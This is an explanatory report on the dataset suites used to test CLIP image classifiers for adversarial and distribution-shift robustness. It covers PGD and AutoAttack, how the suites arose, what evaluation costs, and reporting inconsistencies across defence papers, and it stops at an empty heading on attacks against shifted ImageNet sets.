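# Food-101, DTD, EuroSAT, Stanford Cars, FGVC-Aircraft and ImageNet as tests of robustness in image classifiers

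## What does it mean to test an image classifier for robustness?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a list. Researchers measure its accuracy by running it on a public collection of labelled images and counting how often it is right. A robustness test repeats that count on images that someone has tampered with, or that are of a different sort from those the classifier learned on. Papers generally report results on a fixed group of collections, called a dataset suite, and usually summarize them as an average.

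Six datasets recur in these suites. ImageNet covers 1,000 categories of object and animal. Three of the others are fine-grained, meaning that their classes are varieties of one kind of thing. Food-101 has photographs of 101 dishes, Stanford Cars of 196 car models, and FGVC-Aircraft of 100 aircraft variants. The Describable Textures Dataset (DTD) has pictures of surfaces sorted under 47 adjectives such as "bubbly" and "dotted". EuroSAT has satellite images of ten types of land use and land cover.

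The model under test is usually CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a long list of numbers), and its text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Training made the vectors of matching pairs point in more similar directions and those of mismatched pairs point in less similar ones. This similarity is measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

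### How CLIP arrives at a label

The person running the test writes down the class names and wraps each one in a short text, the prompt, such as "a photo of a [class]". The text encoder turns each prompt into a vector, so 101 dishes give 101 text vectors. The image encoder turns the picture into one more. CLIP's prediction is the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector. A softmax converts the similarities into probabilities:

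p(k | x) = exp(cos(v, tₖ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(v, tⱼ) / τ)

Here x is the picture, v is its vector, tₖ is the text vector of class k, and the sum runs over all classes. The temperature τ determines how strongly a small difference in similarity affects the probabilities. Radford and colleagues learned the temperature during training, but capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100 because training became unstable without the cap. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives CLIP's multiplier as 100, so τ is 0.01.

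Suppose the picture shows a bowl of ramen and the list has three entries: ramen, pho and miso soup. Let their cosine similarities to the picture be 0.28, 0.26 and 0.24 (invented numbers). Multiplying by 100 gives 28, 26 and 24, and the softmax turns these into probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Without the temperature, the probabilities would be 34.0%, 33.3% and 32.7%. The temperature never changes the ranking, but it does change the model's apparent confidence, which matters for attacks.

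This procedure uses no labelled images from the dataset, which is why it is called zero-shot classification. It also makes a mixed suite easy to run, because switching from dishes to satellite images requires a new list of class names but no further training.

### Adversarial examples and the size of an attack

In the ramen example, the cosine similarity for the right answer is 0.02 higher than for a wrong one. An attacker has to close that gap without visibly changing the picture.

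An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The standard way to look for one is to solve a maximisation problem:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the picture, y is its correct label, and δ is the change to the picture. The loss L is a number that grows as the classifier does worse, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute value among the entries of δ, so the condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε lets each pixel value change by at most ε. This limit is called the perturbation budget. The images that satisfy the condition form the ℓ∞ ball around x, which is shaped like a cube.

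Computers store each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Classifiers work with these values on a scale from 0 to 1, so budgets are written as fractions of 255. A budget of 1/255 allows each value to move by one level, about 0.4% of the range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 119 to 121. At 4/255 it may end up anywhere from 116 to 124. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) describes the usual CLIP input as 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. The attacker can therefore make 150,528 small changes, choosing whether to raise or lower each value.

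In the ramen example, the loss before the attack is −ln 0.867, or 0.14. If the attacker turns the image vector so that its similarity with "ramen" drops to 0.269 and its similarity with "pho" rises to 0.271, pho leads by 53.7% to 43.9%. The label is now wrong, and the loss is 0.82. The attack is meant to change the label, but a higher loss doesn't guarantee that. Probabilities of 40% for ramen and 30% for each of two other dishes would give a loss of 0.92, with the label still correct.

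### PGD and AutoAttack

Nobody can check every image in the ball, so attacks search it. The most common search is projected gradient descent, PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack available to someone who uses only gradients. It needs access to the model's weights, and it repeats one update:

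xⁿ⁺¹ = Π( xⁿ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xⁿ, y)) )

The search starts from the original picture or from a random point in the ball. Each round computes the gradient ∇ₓ L, which gives the direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The attack keeps only the sign of the gradient and moves every value up or down by the same small step α. The projection Π then returns any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. For example, with a budget of four levels and a step of one level, a red value of 120 rises to 124 in four rounds if the sign stays positive. A fifth step would make it 125, so the projection returns it to 124. "PGD-10" in a paper means ten such rounds. A single round with a step the size of the whole budget is an older attack, the fast gradient sign method.

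Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to finding the worst image in the ball. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, on networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient attacks would not find much worse images, but granted that isolated ones might exist.

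In practice, PGD often overstated robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many inflated results to the attack's fixed step size and its loss. When a classifier gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the loss rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to follow. For one CIFAR-10 model, the gradient was zero for nearly every pixel value. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, was enough to make the same attack work, showing that the model was less robust than it had looked.

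Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their own step size when progress stalls. One uses the usual loss, and the other uses a loss based on differences between the model's scores, which rescaling the scores does not affect. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries up to 5,000 changes, checking the model's output. Croce and Hein retested more than 50 published models from 35 papers. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and the drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 models. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. It is still a search, so its failure to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists.

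### Reading the scores

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. Robust accuracy can't be interpreted without both details, because a weaker attack makes a model look more robust. Testers commonly save effort by attacking only the images that the undefended model classifies correctly and leaving the rest unchanged, as *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) does.

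Chance accuracy is the score a model gets by always giving the same answer, which is 1/K on a balanced dataset with K classes. It matters in robustness tests because a program that answers "ramen" to every picture is perfectly robust, since no attack can change its answer.

The table shows all three for CLIP without any defence. The accuracies come from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025), which used PGD-10 at ε = 1/255. The class counts come from the dataset table in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021), and the chance column is 1 divided by each count.

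| Dataset | Classes | Chance accuracy | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.1% | 59.69% | 1.15% |
| Food-101 | 101 | 1.0% | 83.88% | 0.70% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 0.5% | 52.02% | 0.02% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 | 1.0% | 20.10% | 0.00% |
| DTD | 47 | 2.1% | 40.64% | 2.98% |
| EuroSAT | 10 | 10.0% | 42.59% | 0.03% |

An attack that changes each pixel value by one brightness level makes CLIP misclassify nearly every image it otherwise gets right. On four of the six datasets, the attacked model is less accurate than a program that always gives the same answer. Chance accuracy also varies widely between the datasets. A defence with 10% robust accuracy is at a hundred times chance on ImageNet but does no better than a constant answer on EuroSAT.

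Averages hide all this, and they also depend on which datasets are included. Malik and colleagues report that undefended CLIP averages 66.52% clean accuracy over 12 datasets, 3.40% under PGD-10 at 1/255 and 0.07% at 4/255. Xing and colleagues had earlier reported 61.51% clean and 2.70% at 1/255 over 16 datasets. The shorter suite is the longer one without ImageNet, SUN397 (scenes), Country211 (photographs to match to countries) and PCAM (tissue images with and without tumours). Averaging the other twelve rows of Xing and colleagues' per-dataset table gives 66.51% and 3.42%, almost exactly Malik and colleagues' figures, so the difference comes from the choice of datasets.

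### Two meanings of "robust"

Everything so far concerns resistance to attack. The same literature also uses "robust" for resistance to distribution shift, a natural difference between training and test images, such as when a classifier trained on photographs is tested on sketches. The test images come from a different source, and no adversary has altered them.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. Synthetic shifts are made by altering existing images with noise, blur, simulated fog or an attack, while natural shifts use unmodified images.

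A model that is better overall will also be better on shifted images. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the shifted images even though it lost 14 points rather than 5. They therefore compute effective robustness, which is accuracy under the shift minus the accuracy that ordinary models with the same clean score would reach. By this measure, adversarially trained models showed average gains of 6.7 and 4.9 points on two datasets that test one type of natural shift, small changes between neighbouring video frames. Their plain accuracy on those frames was still lower, on average, than that of comparable models without the training, and they lost less under the shift because their clean accuracy was lower to begin with.

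CLIP is the clearest example of a model that is robust in one sense but not the other. Radford and colleagues found that the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural distribution shift was up to 75% smaller for zero-shot CLIP models than for ordinary ImageNet models. Under adversarial attack, however, a CLIP model classifies about 1% of ImageNet images correctly.

Training CLIP to resist attacks can also make it worse at classifying difficult images that nobody has attacked. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of CLIP whose image encoders had been retrained on attacked images, a process called adversarial fine-tuning. They scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that an older network consistently got wrong, and 31.6% on photographs of objects with a misleading word attached. Ordinary CLIP scored higher on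 both, although the two groups were comparable on ImageNet itself. The study covered six fine-tuned models and only three ordinary ones from OpenAI, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

The meaning of "robust" in a paper mostly depends on the kind of method proposed. Prompt learning addresses the sensitivity of CLIP's accuracy to the wording of the prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that adding "a" before the class name raised accuracy on one dataset by more than five points. Prompt learning replaces the words of the prompt with vectors trained on a few labelled images, while CLIP itself stays frozen. The aim is to gain accuracy on the training task and keep it on other data, so "robust" here means robust to distribution shift. Adversarial defences try to keep predictions correct under attack while losing as little clean accuracy as possible. *Robust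 CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) calls that loss a well-known drawback of adversarial training. The defences include adversarial fine-tuning, test-time defences, which change the input or the prompt for each image at prediction time, and adversarial prompt tuning, which is prompt learning on attacked images.

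## How did these datasets become the standard test?

None of the six datasets was built to test robustness. They came out between 2009 (ImageNet) and 2019 (EuroSAT), before CLIP existed, and became a robustness test as successive groups of researchers reused an existing list of datasets for new purposes.

Researchers compiled the early lists of test datasets to study transfer learning, in which they train a network on one large dataset and then adapt it to smaller ones. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2019), Kornblith, Shlens and Le measured how well networks trained on ImageNet transferred to twelve other datasets, including Food-101, Stanford Cars, FGVC-Aircraft and DTD but not EuroSAT. The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, which Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues published the same year, had 19 tasks. These included DTD and EuroSAT but not the fine-grained datasets Food-101,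 Stanford Cars and FGVC-Aircraft. Radford and colleagues then tested CLIP on 27 datasets, adding 15 to Kornblith's twelve. The additions included ImageNet and EuroSAT, which brought all six datasets into one list.

Later papers mostly copied a shorter list, which Zhou and colleagues used to test CoOp, their prompt-learning method. They picked 11 public datasets from those used for CLIP: the six in this report, plus Caltech101 (objects), Oxford Pets, Flowers102, SUN397 (scenes) and UCF101 (human actions). Eight of the 11 were already among Kornblith's twelve datasets.

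Zhou and colleagues called their selection "a comprehensive benchmark" because it covers objects, scenes, actions, fine-grained classes, textures and satellite images. That is fair for the range of subjects, but five of the 11 datasets are fine-grained, while textures, satellite images, scenes and actions have only one each. The selection also leaves out medical images, handwritten digits and traffic signs, all of which were on CLIP's longer list.

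### CoOp's splits and prompts

The name of a dataset doesn't fully specify a test. Somebody also has to decide which images are for training, which are for tuning settings (validation) and which are for the final score, and what text goes around the class names. Zhou and colleagues published these choices in one table and released their code. Their entries for the six are:

| Dataset | Prompt | Classes | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
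|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | "a photo of a [class]." | 1,000 | 1.28 million | none | 50,000 |
| Food-101 | "a photo of [class], a type of food." | 101 | 50,500 | 20,200 | 30,300 |
| Stanford Cars | "a photo of a [class]." | 196 | 6,509 | 1,635 | 8,041 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | "a photo of a [class], a type of aircraft." | 100 | 3,334 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| DTD | "[class] texture." | 47 | 2,820 | 1,128 | 1,692 |
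| EuroSAT | "a centered satellite photo of [class]." | 10 | 13,500 | 5,400 | 8,100 |

Food-101, DTD and EuroSAT are all split exactly 50:20:30, which suggests that one procedure produced all three splits. A paper that splits DTD differently uses different test images, even though the dataset has the same name. The table lists no validation images for ImageNet because its 50,000 "test" images are the ones its creators released for validation, and Schlarmann and colleagues call them validation images.

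The test sets also differ in size. EuroSAT has 810 test images per class, DTD has 36 and FGVC-Aircraft has 33. A plain average weights each of the 11 datasets equally, so one DTD image affects the result about 30 times as much as one ImageNet image.

The prompts have changed more than the list of datasets, and even clean accuracy depends on them. On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues measured 62.05% for one version of CLIP with the prompt in the table and 63.71% when they combined many differently worded prompts. They also found that mentioning "texture" on DTD or "satellite" on EuroSAT could improve accuracy significantly.

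Defence papers that share these datasets word their prompts differently:

- Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, cite CLIP and CoOp as the origin of their prompts, yet for DTD they list "a photo of a [class], a type of texture".
- Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, start from "a photo of a [class]" on every dataset, satellite images included.
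- Schlarmann and colleagues wrap each class name in several templates and average the resulting text vectors.

Two papers can therefore run the same model on the same DTD images and start from different clean accuracies.

### The defence papers' overlapping suites

Research on adversarial defences adopted the datasets by two routes, one of which was adversarial fine-tuning. In *Understanding Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, Mao, Geng and colleagues (2023) proposed TeCoA, which retrains CLIP on attacked ImageNet images. They tested it on ImageNet and 15 other datasets to see whether the robustness carried over to data the model had not been retrained on. Xing and colleagues cite TeCoA and a successor, PMG-AFT, as the precedent for their 16 datasets. Schlarmann and colleagues describe their evaluation as similar to TeCoA's, but use ImageNet and 13 others.

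These datasets also became standard through adversarial prompt tuning, which grew out of CoOp and kept its 11 datasets. Both of the 2026 papers above take this approach. Chen and colleagues propose ADAPT, which trains "decoy" prompts to learn misleading shortcuts so that the main prompt doesn't. Liu and colleagues propose CLBP, which lets the image and text sides of CLIP correct each other for each picture.

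This table shows which of the six each suite contains:

| Suite | Datasets | ImageNet | Food-101 | Stanford Cars | FGVC-Aircraft | DTD | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 11 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | 14 | yes | **no** | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Xing and colleagues | 16 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Malik and colleagues | 12 | **no** | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
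| Chen and colleagues | 11 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Liu and colleagues | 11 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The lists of 11, 14 and 16 datasets contain 19 different datasets in total, but only eight appear on all three: ImageNet, Caltech101, Oxford Pets, Flowers102, Stanford Cars, FGVC-Aircraft, DTD and EuroSAT. These eight include every dataset covered in this report except Food-101.

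The share of general-object datasets also varies, from two of CoOp's 11 to six of the 16 used by Xing and colleagues and seven of the 14 used by Schlarmann and colleagues, counting two sets of drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes. This affects average accuracy because results can differ widely between datasets. At an attack budget of 4/255, one of the models that Schlarmann and colleagues trained keeps 74.4% accuracy on STL-10, a set with ten broad object classes, and 2.6% on FGVC-Aircraft.

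Even within one paper, the set of datasets can change from table to table. Schlarmann and colleagues leave ImageNet out of their averages, which cover only the other 13 datasets, because their models were not trained on those. Chen and colleagues use all 11 datasets for their main results but drop ImageNet when they run AutoAttack and when they switch to other versions of CLIP. Liu and colleagues use 11 datasets for most tests but drop UCF101, leaving ten, when they test transfer from ImageNet to other data.

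### Why researchers keep reusing them

Authors most often justify using these datasets by precedent. Xing and colleagues write that they follow previous work. Liu and colleagues refer to "standard benchmarks for CLIP adversarial robustness", and Chen and colleagues to "a standard suite of 11 datasets". Zhou and colleagues had presented the datasets as their own selection, but by 2026 using them was a convention that authors did not need to defend.

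The other stated reason is variety, which Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both give in much the same terms as CoOp. This is a reasonable argument for a test of prompt learning, because a prompt fitted to one subject may fail on another, but it is weaker for a test of attacks, because variety of subject doesn't necessarily bring variety in how images respond to tiny pixel changes. The passages that introduce the datasets in these defence papers include no argument that the chosen sets are especially suitable for measuring resistance to attack.

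#### Comparability with older results

Researchers need to compare a new defence with earlier ones, which is easier if they use the same datasets. Schlarmann and colleagues' method needs no labels and could be trained on any collection of images, but they chose ImageNet "in order to stay comparable to TeCoA".

Liu and colleagues' motive has to be inferred, but there is good evidence that it was the same. Their transfer test uses all ten datasets that appear in both CoOp's 11 and the 16 of Xing and colleagues, leaving out only UCF101 from CoOp's set. Their figures for undefended CLIP also match those of Xing and colleagues to two decimal places on the six datasets covered here, with and without an attack. They most likely reused the published figures or ran the same code with the same settings.

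Papers that use the same datasets can still report numbers that aren't comparable. Liu and colleagues list TeCoA's clean accuracy on ImageNet as 34.89%. Schlarmann and colleagues measured 54.6% for the model that TeCoA's creators released, and 70.3% for a version they retrained themselves with different settings. All three figures are supposed to describe the same method, trained on ImageNet at a budget of 1/255, yet they span 35 points, far more than most papers claim as an improvement. If a reader takes TeCoA's score from one paper and a new defence's score from another, the difference could come almost entirely from training settings.

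Averages can also be wrong for a simpler reason, an arithmetic error. Chen and colleagues report that ADAPT's clean accuracy on base classes (the half of each dataset's classes used in training) averages 60.04% over all 11 datasets and is 47.07% on ImageNet, so the average over the other ten must be 61.34%. Their AutoAttack table, which is labelled as averaging ten datasets, gives 55.76%, the sum of the ten scores divided by 11. Dividing by 11 also reproduces the printed averages for the other four methods in the table.

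The error also affects robust accuracy under PGD on new classes, the half kept for testing. Leaving out ImageNet should raise ADAPT's average from 15.65% to 15.84%, but the table lists 14.41%. If the AutoAttack figures contain the same error, ADAPT's 12.59% should be about 13.85%. The ranking of the methods doesn't change, because the error shrinks every score by the same factor. But a comparison with any other paper's ten-dataset average would be off by a tenth.

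#### Shared code

Chen and colleagues built ADAPT on the code of CoOp and of APT, an earlier adversarial prompt-tuning method. Schlarmann and colleagues based their evaluation on CLIP_benchmark, a public program for testing CLIP models. Neither group says that the software determined which datasets they chose.

Shared code probably helps keep a suite in place. Researchers who start from existing code can reuse its splits, class names and many small decisions that would be tedious to repeat. In CoOp, for instance, Zhou and colleagues discarded two categories of Caltech101 and represented each UCF101 video by its middle frame. Anyone who adds a twelfth dataset has to make such decisions for it and rerun every competing method on it, because earlier papers don't report those results.

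### What an attack on the whole suite costs

A robustness test is far more expensive than an ordinary one. To classify an image, CLIP needs one forward pass, meaning one run of the picture through the network. Each step of PGD needs a forward pass and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. Chen and colleagues evaluate with 100 steps. The number of forward-backward passes is then 100 times the number of test images, if every image is attacked once. Applied to the test sizes in CoOp's table, this gives:

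| Test set | Images | Passes for a 100-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Food-101 | 30,300 | 3,030,000 |
| EuroSAT | 8,100 | 810,000 |
| Stanford Cars | 8,041 | 804,100 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 3,333 | 333,300 |
| DTD | 1,692 | 169,200 |
| All 11 CoOp datasets | 133,696 | 13,369,600 |

ImageNet accounts for 37% of the total, and DTD for just over 1%. Chen and colleagues measured a prediction time of about 1.7 milliseconds per image on one graphics card. At that speed, the forward passes would take 2.4 hours on ImageNet, five minutes on DTD and 6.3 hours on the full suite, and the backward passes would add to these times.

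Doing that once is practical, but a paper requires many runs. Chen and colleagues compare five methods at two budgets in their main test, which takes about 134 million forward passes, or 63 hours on the same card. Training takes additional time. They measured 5.83 hours to train APT on ImageNet and about 13 minutes on DTD.

Test-time defences take much longer to attack, because an attacker who knows about the defence has to run it at every step. In its main setting, CLBP makes 32 altered copies of each image and combines the predictions, which Liu and colleagues timed at 0.227 seconds per image. If each of the attack's 100 steps took only that long, attacking all of DTD would take nearly 11 hours on one graphics card, and attacking ImageNet about 13 days.

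The pattern of tests in these papers suggests that the amount of computation required affects which datasets are used, although none of the papers gives this as the reason for its choice. Chen and colleagues drop their largest dataset when they move to AutoAttack, which takes more computation. Liu and colleagues test their design choices mainly on Caltech101 and DTD, which have only 2,465 and 1,692 test images. Schlarmann and colleagues do cite computation as the reason for not attacking a larger image-reading chatbot.

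Another way to reduce computation is to attack only a sample of the images. Schlarmann and colleagues measure clean accuracy on every image but robust accuracy on 1,000 images per dataset. A 100-step attack on their 14,000 sampled images takes 1.4 million passes, less than a third of what the full ImageNet test set would need. Sampling makes the scores less precise, and with 1,000 images the 95% margin of error on a single score can reach 3.1 percentage points in either direction.

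Small test sets have the same problem even when researchers use every image. On DTD, the margin of error can reach 2.4 points. Liu and colleagues measured robust accuracies of 46.63%, 47.67% and 47.34% on DTD with 8, 16 and 32 copies of each image, and sensibly treated the differences as noise.

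## What does ImageNet do in these tests?

Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced ImageNet in 2009 as a picture collection for WordNet. WordNet is a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, with "husky" under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". The researchers searched the web for pictures of each noun, then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check that each picture matched the noun. The collection grew to about 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories.

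Papers that report a score on "ImageNet" nearly always use a smaller version with 1,000 categories, which its creators made for an annual competition. The categories include "espresso", "volleyball" and about 120 breeds of dog. The organisers never released the labels of the 100,000 test images, so researchers report scores on the validation images instead.

Robustness researchers train defences and prompts on this version of ImageNet, test on it, and compare scores on it with scores on four later datasets that keep its class names but change the pictures. The first two uses conflict when one paper does both.

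### The advantage of testing on the source dataset

Methods differ greatly in how much of ImageNet they train on. For adversarial fine-tuning, Schlarmann and colleagues went through the training images twice, attacking each one with ten steps of PGD. They estimated that this took about 0.2% of the computation used for CLIP's original training. Prompt learning needs far less data. Chen and colleagues used 16 images per class, or 16,000 in all.

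Either way, the validation images are new to the model but the 1,000 class names are not. How much this helps depends on whether the method uses the labels. TeCoA does, by pulling each attacked image towards the text vector of its correct class. FARE, the method that Schlarmann and colleagues propose, ignores the labels and keeps the attacked image's vector close to the one that the original CLIP gave the clean image. They trained both on the same ImageNet pictures at a budget of 4/255 and got these accuracies:

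| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

TeCoA leads FARE by 11 points in robust accuracy on ImageNet but trails by half a point elsewhere. Adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy, but TeCoA's clean accuracy on ImageNet is slightly above that of undefended CLIP, and a version trained at the smaller budget of 2/255 reached 80.2%. Training on ImageNet labels taught the model to sort pictures into those 1,000 classes, on top of any resistance to attack. On the other datasets, TeCoA lost 19 points of clean accuracy and FARE lost 12. Schlarmann and colleagues explain that TeCoA trains against a fixed set of text vectors, the ImageNet class names,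 and nothing in the training protects the image encoder's match with other names.

The paper attributes TeCoA's lead on ImageNet to its supervised training. The paper's average covers only the 13 datasets that none of the models were trained on. Including ImageNet as a fourteenth would change the result, putting TeCoA ahead, 32.8% to 32.5%.

Leaving out ImageNet doesn't remove all of TeCoA's advantage, because some of the other datasets have similar classes. At 4/255, TeCoA also beats FARE on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which use ImageNet's class names, and on Oxford Pets, whose breeds overlap with ImageNet's. Its other two wins are on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small pictures of everyday objects and animals. However, FARE wins on Caltech101, which also contains pictures of common objects.

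### TinyImageNet or ImageNet?

Xing and colleagues proposed TTC, a test-time defence that needs no training. For comparison, they fine-tuned TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE themselves, using TinyImageNet rather than the full ImageNet. TinyImageNet has 500 training images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. That is 100,000 images, about 8% of the number in ImageNet, and they held out a tenth of them.

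Liu and colleagues compare their defence, CLBP, with the same three methods. They state that all the trained models in the comparison learned from ImageNet, for five epochs (passes through the training data). The table sets the two papers' figures side by side, with clean accuracy first and robust accuracy at 1/255 second:

| Model | Tested on TinyImageNet (Xing and colleagues) | Tested on ImageNet (Xing and colleagues) | Tested on ImageNet (Liu and colleagues) |
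|---|---|---|---|
| *Stated training data* | *TinyImageNet* | *TinyImageNet* | *ImageNet* |
| TeCoA | 70.86% / 48.64% | 34.89% / 18.89% | 34.89% / 18.89% |
| PMG-AFT | 66.85% / 46.12% | 36.12% / 21.43% | 36.12% / 21.43% |
| FARE | 73.63% / 25.47% | 48.79% / 14.00% | 48.79% / 14.00% |

The last two columns are identical, and so are the figures for the other nine datasets in Liu and colleagues' table. In all, 60 figures match to two decimal places, which could not happen if the two groups had trained on different data.

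Liu and colleagues seem to have copied Xing and colleagues' published results rather than trained the models again, which probably explains the match. Both papers report results for FARE under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which tries to raise the score of a wrong class above that of the right one. Xing and colleagues' table gives FARE a robust accuracy of 27.71% on both ImageNet and TinyImageNet. The ImageNet figure is almost certainly a copying error, because their printed average over 16 datasets works out only if it is about 14.9%. Liu and colleagues report an average of 23.23% over eight datasets. Xing and colleagues' per-dataset figures produce that average with the erroneous 27.71%, but would give 21.6% with the corrected figure.

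The scores are also consistent with training on TinyImageNet. All three models have higher clean accuracy than undefended CLIP on TinyImageNet (where CLIP scores 57.64%) but much lower clean accuracy than CLIP on ImageNet (where it scores 59.69%). In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, a TeCoA model that was actually trained on ImageNet did better on ImageNet than undefended CLIP. The mix-up probably explains much of why Schlarmann and colleagues report far higher clean accuracy for TeCoA on ImageNet than Liu and colleagues do.

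#### What this does to the comparison

CLBP was trained on ImageNet, using full-size pictures of 1,000 classes. Liu and colleagues compare it with three methods trained on thumbnails of 200 classes. CLBP's average robust accuracy is 52.77%, against 22.97% for PMG-AFT, the best of the three. Some of that 30-point lead could come from the difference in training data.

A rough idea of how much is available from Chen and colleagues, who tested a TeCoA model with ImageNet as its source dataset, at a budget of 4/255. Xing and colleagues tested their TinyImageNet version at the same budget. Nine target datasets appear in both papers, and averaging over them gives:

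- 11.3% robust accuracy for the ImageNet model, under a 100-step attack
- 5.4% for the TinyImageNet model, under a weaker 10-step attack

On ImageNet itself, the scores were 10.14% and 3.00%. The two groups' training settings may differ in other ways, so the source dataset may not explain the whole gap, but it could plausibly double a model's robust accuracy. Even if PMG-AFT's accuracy doubled, it would still be behind CLBP at 1/255, so the ranking is probably right, but the size of the lead is unreliable. CLBP's lead over test-time defences such as TTC is unaffected, because those defences don't train on any images.

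Liu and colleagues also include ImageNet in an average they call zero-shot, although CLBP trained on it. This affects their claim that CLBP gains robustness without losing clean accuracy. Over all ten datasets, CLBP averages 59.99% on clean images and undefended CLIP averages 59.60%. Without ImageNet, CLBP averages 59.32% and CLIP 59.59%, so CLBP's lead comes entirely from the dataset it trained on. Both differences are small, and CLBP's clean accuracy is still remarkably high for a defended model.

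Xing and colleagues avoid this problem by printing the TinyImageNet scores in a separate row and leaving them out of the average. The same advantage appears in that row, where TeCoA is 2.5 points more robust than PMG-AFT. On the average of the 16 other datasets, TeCoA is 2.2 points less robust.

### The four shifted versions

A model that does well on ImageNet may have learned what a teapot looks like, or only what teapots look like in ImageNet's photographs. Researchers have built several datasets to tell these apart, and papers on prompt learning usually report four of them:

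- **ImageNetV2** changes only the sample. Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could and gathered 10,000 new photographs, ten per class. Existing classifiers lost 11 to 14 points on them.
- **ImageNet-Sketch** removes colour and most texture. Haohan Wang and colleagues (2019) collected about 50,000 black-and-white drawings of the 1,000 classes.
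- **ImageNet-A** changes the difficulty. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) kept 7,500 photographs, from 200 classes, that a standard network called ResNet-50 had misclassified. The "A" stands for "adversarial", although nobody altered the pictures.
- **ImageNet-R** changes the medium. Hendrycks and another group of colleagues (2021) gathered 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 classes.

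Zhou and colleagues used these four sets to check whether CoOp's prompts, trained on 16 images per ImageNet class, would still work on other kinds of picture. Nobody attacked the images in this test. For the version of CLIP known as ViT-B/32, they reported these accuracies:

| Prompt | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 62.05% | 54.79% | 40.82% | 29.57% | 65.99% |
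| CoOp, 16 trained vectors | 66.85% | 58.08% | 40.44% | 30.62% | 64.45% |
| CoOp, 4 trained vectors | 66.34% | 58.24% | 41.48% | 31.34% | 65.78% |

With 16 vectors, CoOp beat the hand-written prompt by 4.8 points on ImageNet and 3.3 on ImageNetV2, but by an average of only 0.6 over all four shifted sets. It did worse than the hand-written prompt on drawings and renditions. Most of what the prompt learned therefore helped with photographs like those in ImageNet but not with other pictures of the same things. The shorter prompt scored half a point lower on ImageNet but higher on every shifted set, which suggests that the longer one fitted its training images too closely.

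#### Attacks on the shifted sets

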